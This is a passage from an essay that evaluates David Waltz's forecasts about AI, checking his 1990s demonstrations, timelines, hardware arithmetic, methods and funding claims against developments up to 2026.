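The main reason is that a chess match tests the whole task. The board and the rules are the same in every game, and a program that can beat the world champion should be able to beat almost anyone else. RALPH's trip tested only steering, mostly on highways, with two experts ready to take over. They had to steer for about one mile in every 55, which was impressive for a research project but far too often for a driverless taxi.

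Even a perfect trip would have been very weak evidence of safety. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, or 93 times the length of the trip. If a car crashes at a rate of *r* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a crash is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is 3. A car would therefore have to drive about 800,000 miles, or 280 trips across the country, without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than those drivers. For crashes that kill or seriously injure someone, the same calculation gives 14 million miles, or about 5,000 trips. Freeways have different crash rates from city streets, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

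Developers also have to find rare situations before they can make a car handle them. In *Where autonomous vehicles will go next* (Lindahl, 2026), Jochem gives the example of Pittsburgh residents who reserve parking spaces in winter by putting chairs in them. A self-driving car from another city has to learn this custom, which locals understand at once. Chess, by contrast, has a fixed set of pieces, and a chess program's blunders don't injure anyone.

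### From the Robbins problem to the Riemann hypothesis

The third demonstration was a proof by a program at Argonne National Laboratory. It concerned Boolean algebra, the rules for combining statements with "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that three equations are enough to produce all of these rules. Two of them say only that order and grouping make no difference in a chain of "or"s. Herbert Robbins then suggested a simpler third equation. With + for "or" and *n* for "not", it reads:

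*n*(*n*(*x* + *y*) + *n*(*x* + *n*(*y*))) = *x*

The equation is true in Boolean algebra. It amounts to saying that "*x* or *y*" and "*x* or not *y*" are both true exactly when *x* is. But for 60 years nobody could establish whether the three equations, with Robbins's in place of Huntington's, still imply all the other laws of Boolean algebra.

*Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) announced that they do. William McCune's program, EQP, combined equations to get new ones, simplified them and discarded those that grew too long. It was trying to prove that there are two elements *c* and *d* for which "not (*c* or *d*)" equals "not *c*", a condition that earlier work had shown to be sufficient. The successful search took about eight days. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation* reports that there were fourteen searches, which used about five weeks of computer time in all.

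Waltz wrote that the method "would be considered creative if done by humans", a remark that closely follows The New York Times's report. That is generous praise for a systematic search whose target and strategy were supplied by people. Mathematicians who studied the proof gained "little insight" from it, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. A mailing-list post from the time, *breakthrough in AI*, also places the problem on the fringe between mathematics proper and mathematical logic. Still, the proof was correct, and people had failed to find one.

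AI has since helped solve a central problem in mathematics. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared in November 2026. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In the same month, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on certain problems. Its system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). Human experts have gone through this proof and understood it, according to Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), so they may learn more from it than they did from EQP's proof.

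Mathematics avoids the difficulty that held up driving, which is that a car can't undo a failed attempt. A program needs to find a proof only once, and others can then check it, so EQP's thirteen unsuccessful searches wasted only computer time.

### Faint galaxies and airline bookings

The star classifier Waltz mentioned was SKICAT, which Usama Fayyad of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built with Nicholas Weir and George Djorgovski of Caltech. It classified objects in photographs from the Palomar Observatory's sky survey with about 94% accuracy, even objects too faint for astronomers to classify by eye.

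"Superhuman accuracy" here means that SKICAT classified objects more accurately than a person looking at the same photographs, though it learned from examples that people had classified. Astronomers used sharper images of small patches of the sky, taken with a more sensitive camera, to decide which objects were stars and which were galaxies. SKICAT then learned to recognize the same objects in the poorer photographs.

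There was little room to improve on 94%, and later progress has mostly been in the amount and variety of work. The Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in 2025, is designed to send up to ten million alerts a night about objects that have moved or changed in brightness. Astronomers use learned classifiers to sort these objects into many types, such as exploding stars and asteroids, often quickly enough to point another telescope at them.

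The last demonstration, PEGASUS, came from Victor Zue's group at MIT. It converted a spoken request into a structured description of what the caller wanted, translated that into a command for American Airlines' reservation system, and put the reply into a form the caller could use. PEGASUS was a laboratory prototype, and its developers had done only preliminary tests. Waltz wrote that it "allows subscribers" to book flights, which makes it sound like a commercial service, but the subscribers were those of the airline's existing system, EAASY SABRE.

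PEGASUS could handle only requests about air travel. Current voice agents can discuss almost any subject in dozens of languages, and callers can interrupt them. OpenAI's GPT-4o, announced in 2024, processed speech directly and replied in about a third of a second on average, roughly as fast as a person. Later systems are clearly better in all five areas, so the forecast that the five demonstrations pointed to more impressive capabilities was correct. The improvement is smallest in sorting stars from galaxies, where the 1990s program was already very good.

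### Conversation

Near the end of the paper, Waltz named three kinds of system on which "work is progressing". The first would converse in natural language. Doyle and Dean's standard for this requires long dialogues in which each side gradually understands the other better.

Medical consultations are a good test because a doctor's next question depends on the patient's last answer. Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, had actors play patients in text chats with either Google's experimental system AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors. Across 159 cases, AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialist physicians rated its conversations higher on most measures. The doctors were at a disadvantage because they don't usually diagnose people by typing. But AMIE asked sensible questions and used the answers, which no system could do across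 such a range of complaints in 1997. That is enough to bear out the forecast, more completely than the other two, whether or not AMIE is the better doctor.

### Perception and common sense

Waltz was gloomy about perception in *The Importance of Importance*. He called machine pattern recognition "very primitive" and complained that most AI programs started from a list of objects that someone had already picked out of the scene. Babies do better at four and a half months, when they expect a rod whose middle is hidden behind a block to be in one piece and are surprised if it turns out to be two.

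Current models still make more mistakes in seeing than in reasoning. Kelly and colleagues (November 2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual errors than with text. This fits Waltz's view that the hard part comes before reasoning.

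These scores exaggerate the problem somewhat, because Kelly and colleagues built the questions from ones that some model had already answered wrongly. Everyday questions are presumably easier. But even small error rates matter in repeated use. If a system is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has only an 86% chance of getting five answers in a row right. Models now have a good deal of common sense, but a person who could answer one of these questions would rarely fail if it were slightly reworded.

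Robots' abilities are similarly uneven. Robot vacuum cleaners have navigated ordinary homes since the early 2000s, but they do only one job. In 2025 the startup Physical Intelligence demonstrated its π0.5 model on robots that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in houses that were not in the training data. The robots sometimes failed, and the company chose the tasks. That October, 1X began taking orders for its household robot Neo, with plans for remote staff to guide it through chores it had not learned.

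The forecast has come true, mainly because of self-driving cars. Waltz promised only systems that "perceive and respond to their surroundings", and a car that drives itself through San Francisco does that on streets that nobody set up for it. A robot that could do most housework unaided in a stranger's home would be much stronger evidence, but the record doesn't yet include one.

### Access to knowledge

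The third aim, to "encode and provide useful access to all of human knowledge and expertise", was the most ambitious as written. No system contains all of it, and much expertise, such as a surgeon's touch, may never have been written down. The least demanding reading of the aim requires useful answers across most fields.

On that reading, progress has been very fast. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an older and much harder test than Kelly and colleagues', consists of expert-level questions from many disciplines, and few people could answer many of those outside their own field. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 74.2% for a model using tools.

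Useful access also depends on whether users can trust the answers. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters check about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources, and major factual errors in 20%. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and questions about recent news are harder than questions about settled knowledge, so these figures don't measure the error rate for AI in 2026. They do show that answers from a system with access to a great deal of information can still need checking.

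The forecast was correct, because an answer can be useful without being completely reliable, like advice from a knowledgeable friend. But a friend is more likely than an AI system to admit to not knowing, and a reader who has to check every important answer gains less than Waltz suggests.

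## Timing and means: "decades away", methods and money

Waltz forecast that AI's ultimate promises were "still decades away", which means at least twenty years. He was right, since nobody had fulfilled any of them before 2017. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol by then, but it could only play Go, and neither psychologists nor computer scientists had a general account of intelligence. The forecast was also fairly safe, because even Vernor Vinge, one of the boldest forecasters of the 1990s, had allowed thirty years for superhuman intelligence when he wrote in 1993.

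### How far each promise had come by 2026

If "decades away" is read as a longer span, the three promises have to be judged separately. Designing intelligent artifacts is the nearest to fulfillment. Waltz set no test for it, but "decades away" is right under either of two definitions. If an artifact is intelligent when it can converse on most subjects and solve problems that experts had failed to solve, current models qualify, and they arrived a little under thirty years after the paper. If it has to do whatever a capable person can do, nobody has built one yet.

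Understanding human intelligence is much further off. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The human brain has about 86 billion. A wiring diagram also explains little by itself. Biologists have had one for the 302 neurons of a small roundworm since 1986 and still can't predict much of the worm's behavior from it.

Work on the third promise, an abstract understanding of intelligence, has produced definitions but no accepted theory. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed scoring an agent by the reward it would earn in every computable environment, with each environment weighted by 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the length of the shortest program that generates it. Simple environments therefore count most. No program can calculate *K* in general, and the formula doesn't explain how an agent could score well. The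 linguist Emily Bender, a severe critic of AI, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that even the field's name still lacks a precise definition, and many of AI's admirers would agree.

Waltz had expected scientists to understand cognition before anyone built a truly intelligent machine. He published "The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines" in the journal Daedalus in 1988, while he worked at Thinking Machines. The essay said such a machine would need a science of cognition, software and hardware. He thought the hardware would be the easiest. Engineers have since made a lot of progress on the software and hardware, though most of the science of cognition is still missing.

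### The dispute over what is left

On November 10, 2026, two groups published very different views of how near human-level AI is. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The group gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

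Their timelines had shortened earlier in the year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

The main new evidence in November was an estimate from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR put Anthropic's rate of AI progress at about twice its historical level and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7 (roughly 2 to the power 0.8). Under their most aggressive model in August, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4%.

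They then projected the trend forward in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing promising experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending the speedup that people report from using AI gave mid-2028. Among the runs of their own model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027.

These methods agree, but they are less independent than they seem, because several use the METR estimate and another uses Anthropic's own account of how much research it has automated. METR also said it would not be surprised by a total speedup from 1.3 to 3. If AI is responsible for 80% of it, the same calculation gives an effect between 1.2 and 2.4. The lower figure would be much less alarming, since Lifland and colleagues use 1.2 as an estimate for May.

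Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect rapid progress and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. They also argue that people and organizations will change more slowly than the technology. This matters for AI's effects on society but has little bearing on Waltz's promise, since slow adoption by hospitals wouldn't make a machine less intelligent.

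The Remote Labor Index offers some evidence on the chasm. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

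The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% by July 2026. Part of that increase came from better use of the models. A second agent, acting as a demanding client, inspected the work and sent it back for correction, and the leading model had a budget of up to $150 per project while others had $50. Improvements to the system around a model are still as useful to a client as improvements to the model itself. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort in its release results.

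So AI is improving quickly at work that no program can grade, which counts against treating the chasm as permanent. But a freelance project comes with a brief that says what the client wants, while a researcher has to find out what is worth doing. Results from the research institute Epoch AI are also mixed. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the institute's own tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, and the best models met about 65% of the grading criteria. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard expected of an employee.

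Waltz's prediction would hold even if the fastest of these forecasts came true. Machines that outperformed top experts in 2027 would have arrived thirty years after his paper, so he would have been too pessimistic only if by "decades" he meant four or more.

### The arithmetic of 1988

Waltz's 1988 essay is more informative because it gives dates and shows how he reached them. He started from the Connection Machine, his employer's parallel computer, which processed 3.6 × 10¹² bits a second and cost $4 million. Five of them would cost $20 million, as much as the most expensive supercomputer of the day. Together they would have about one four-millionth of the processing power that the computer scientist Jacob Schwartz, writing in the same issue, estimated for the brain.

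DARPA aimed for a thousandfold increase in computing power over ten years. At that rate, a four-millionfold increase would take about 22 years. Waltz allowed around 25 years, which gave him a date of 2012.

Schwartz estimated that imitating the brain neuron by neuron might take 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second. Waltz's figures imply 7.2 × 10¹⁹ bits a second, so he was in effect counting 72 bits per operation, which is close to the size of the 64-bit numbers used in scientific computing.

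In late 2012 the world's fastest computer was Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It cost about $97 million and performed 1.76 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on 64-bit numbers. At the same price per unit of speed, $20 million would have bought about 1/275 of the computing speed Schwartz estimated.

Chips designed for AI later closed most of the gap by using shorter numbers. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and sold for roughly $30,000. A thousand of them, costing about $30 million without the surrounding equipment, would match Schwartz's estimate. Waltz's $20 million was equivalent to about $50 million by then, after inflation, so by this measure he was about ten years early. If each operation is counted as 72 bits, as Waltz did, the chips would cost about $135 million.

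Waltz needed 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes of memory. Two gigabytes cost about $1 million in 1988, so the total would have been $20 trillion. He assumed that prices would keep falling tenfold every five years. At that rate, the cost would take thirty years to fall a millionfold to $20 million, which gave him a date of about 2017.

That required a price of 50 cents a gigabyte. Computer memory cost around $7 a gigabyte in 2017, so the total would have been about $280 million. Waltz added in a footnote that disks would be cheap enough well before then, and they reached 50 cents a gigabyte around 2005.

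The brain estimate is a bigger source of error than the prices. Schwartz counted 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and allowed five bytes for each, for a total of 5 × 10¹⁵ bytes. That is an eighth of the figure Waltz used, and that much memory would have cost about $35 million in 2017. Schwartz warned that his estimates were uncertain by a factor of roughly 100. At Waltz's assumed rates, an error of that size would move the date for processing power by about seven years in either direction and the date for memory by ten.

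Ten years later, in *The Importance of Importance*, Waltz said affordable computers would match human abilities "at least in principle" within twenty years, or by 2018. He used a chart based on the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose best-known estimate for the brain is about 10¹⁴ instructions a second, a ten-thousandth of Schwartz's. In 2017, Nvidia's V100 chip, which cost around $10,000, could perform about 10¹⁴ simple operations a second.

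| Waltz's estimate | Date he gave | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The brain's processing power for $20 million (1988) | 2012 | About 2022 on Schwartz's count, with 16-bit chips and allowing for inflation |
| The brain's memory for $20 million (1988) | About 2017 | About $280 million in 2017, though disks were cheap enough by about 2005 |
| Human-level intelligence (1988) | "Well beyond 2017" | Not reached by 2017 |
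| Affordable computing to match human abilities (1998) | 2018 | Met on Moravec's estimate but not on Schwartz's |
| A threat to human Go champions (1998) | Not "anytime soon" | Nearly 18 years |

The 2017 date was a forecast for hardware, not for human-level AI. Waltz thought a machine with the power of a brain might then need up to twenty years of education, as a person does, and that researchers would have to try more than once. He was too pessimistic about training time. Developers now train a large model in months because thousands of chips can process different pieces of text at the same time.

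### Learning against hand-coding

Waltz's 1988 essay is also the best guide to how developers would build current AI. He wrote that he saw "no way" to extend traditional methods to humanlike intelligence. One example was the rule that birds can fly. A programmer can add an exception for penguins, but then has to deal with dead birds, birds with clipped wings and birds whose feet are stuck in cement. He also doubted that people could write such a large system by hand, since software teams work best with about five members. He thought the machine would have to learn much of its structure from experience, on parallel hardware.

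That is broadly how a language model works. It is a neural network that starts with random connection strengths and repeatedly guesses the next fragment of a word in a text. After each batch of guesses, backpropagation calculates how much each connection contributed to the error, and the training program adjusts the connections slightly. Developers then train the model further by rewarding good answers. Waltz described the central difficulty as "credit assignment", or deciding which of perhaps trillions of elements to change after a reward or punishment.

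He also suggested having a system that works from memory propose solutions and a logical program check them. AlphaGo worked somewhat like this, with networks suggesting moves and a search testing them. So do language models that write mathematical proofs for a separate program to verify.

But Waltz thought learning would produce only the modules of an intelligent system. He considered it very unlikely that a large, randomly connected network could organize itself into a whole mind. Engineers do design a language model's overall layout, but almost all the knowledge in it comes from training. Waltz's own method, memory-based reasoning, also differs from a language model because it keeps each past case as a separate record. It more closely resembles the document searches that many AI systems now run before answering.

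By 1998 he was less confident in learning. In *The Importance of Importance* he said that statistical methods applied to text "simply won't do it all" unless researchers also solved perception, and that large amounts of hand-coding would be essential. He praised Inquizit, a language program with 350,000 word senses that two people had spent 14 years building. This was his worst judgment about methods, because models trained mainly on text have far surpassed such programs. He was partly right about perception, which is still a weakness, and developers now also train many models on images and sound.

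The 1997 white paper is closer to the address than to the 1988 essay. To remedy the failures of expert systems, Waltz proposed better ways to interview experts, automatic learning, and encoded common sense to fill the gaps. He also praised hybrids of symbols and brain-inspired methods. Thousands of expert systems were in use by then, and they worked well on narrow, repetitive tasks. But builders could rarely move knowledge from one system to another, so each new application needed its own interviews and code. Language models largely avoid this problem by learning from what people have already written.

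The paper's forecast that research on common sense, knowledge representation, perception, learning and planning would lead to new applications was partly correct. Learning and perception contributed most, and encoded common sense very little. Hand-coding helped in one unexpected way, by supplying the categories for ImageNet, the image collection behind the breakthrough in computer vision. ImageNet's organizers took them from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that Waltz had praised in 1998.

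Waltz correctly forecast that AI would spread as computers became cheaper, smaller and more powerful. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin with a neural network they had trained on two graphics cards made for video games. The basic method was decades old, but it had needed more data and faster hardware.

### Who paid for the research

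Waltz told Congress that industry "could not have justified" the work behind AI's successes. There is considerable evidence for this in the history of neural networks. The US Office of Naval Research and a private foundation supported the 1986 work that made backpropagation widely known. The Air Force and the National Science Foundation supported early research on reinforcement learning, which trains programs through rewards. Canadian public funding supported Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto through years when few companies were interested.

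This is weaker support for Waltz's specific argument about federal money, because some of the decisive funding was Canadian and DARPA had long preferred other approaches to AI. In the same issue of Daedalus as Waltz's essay, Seymour Papert told the story as a fairy tale in which a jealous sister, symbolic AI, wanted "Lord DARPA" and his money for herself.

Industry also did more fundamental research than Waltz allowed. In the 1970s IBM researchers were using the statistics of word sequences to recognize speech, an ancestor of today's language models. At AT&T's Bell Labs, Yann LeCun's group developed neural networks that read handwritten checks. Waltz's "could not" is therefore too strong, although IBM and AT&T were unusually large and secure companies, so their work doesn't show that a typical firm would have paid for such research.

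Since then, companies have taken over the most expensive research. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind current language models, in 2017. According to Stanford University's AI Index, industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on computing for research and development, whereas US civilian agencies budgeted about $1.8 billion for all their AI research in 2023.

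Companies began spending on this scale only after earlier research had shown that the methods worked. The forecast that progress would need sustained fundamental research has held for the advances made so far. Waltz did not say who would have to pay for that research after 1997, although the booklet's purpose makes his preference clear.

### The mouse and other spin-offs

Douglas Engelbart's group developed the mouse in the 1960s at the Stanford Research Institute. The group was not an AI laboratory, and the institute had a separate AI group. Engelbart wanted to help people think better, which many of his contemporaries saw as an alternative to building machines that think.

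Much of the rest of Waltz's list has similar problems. Gary Starkweather invented the laser printer at Xerox. Object-oriented programming began with Simula, a simulation language developed at the Norwegian Computing Center. The strongest examples are the programming languages Lisp, Prolog and Scheme, which did come from AI research, and the algebra program Macsyma. Time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, is also a reasonable claim, since the AI pioneer John McCarthy was one of its main early advocates.

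The forecast that AI would keep producing spin-offs has proved only partly right. One possible spin-off is the CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites have used since about 2000 to block bots. Its inventors at Carnegie Mellon based it on tasks that AI could not yet do, though they were working mainly on security. Another is software such as Google's JAX, which AI researchers built to train neural networks and physicists now also use for simulations. Neither is nearly as important as the personal computer or email, and most of what AI research has produced since 1997 has been AI systems.
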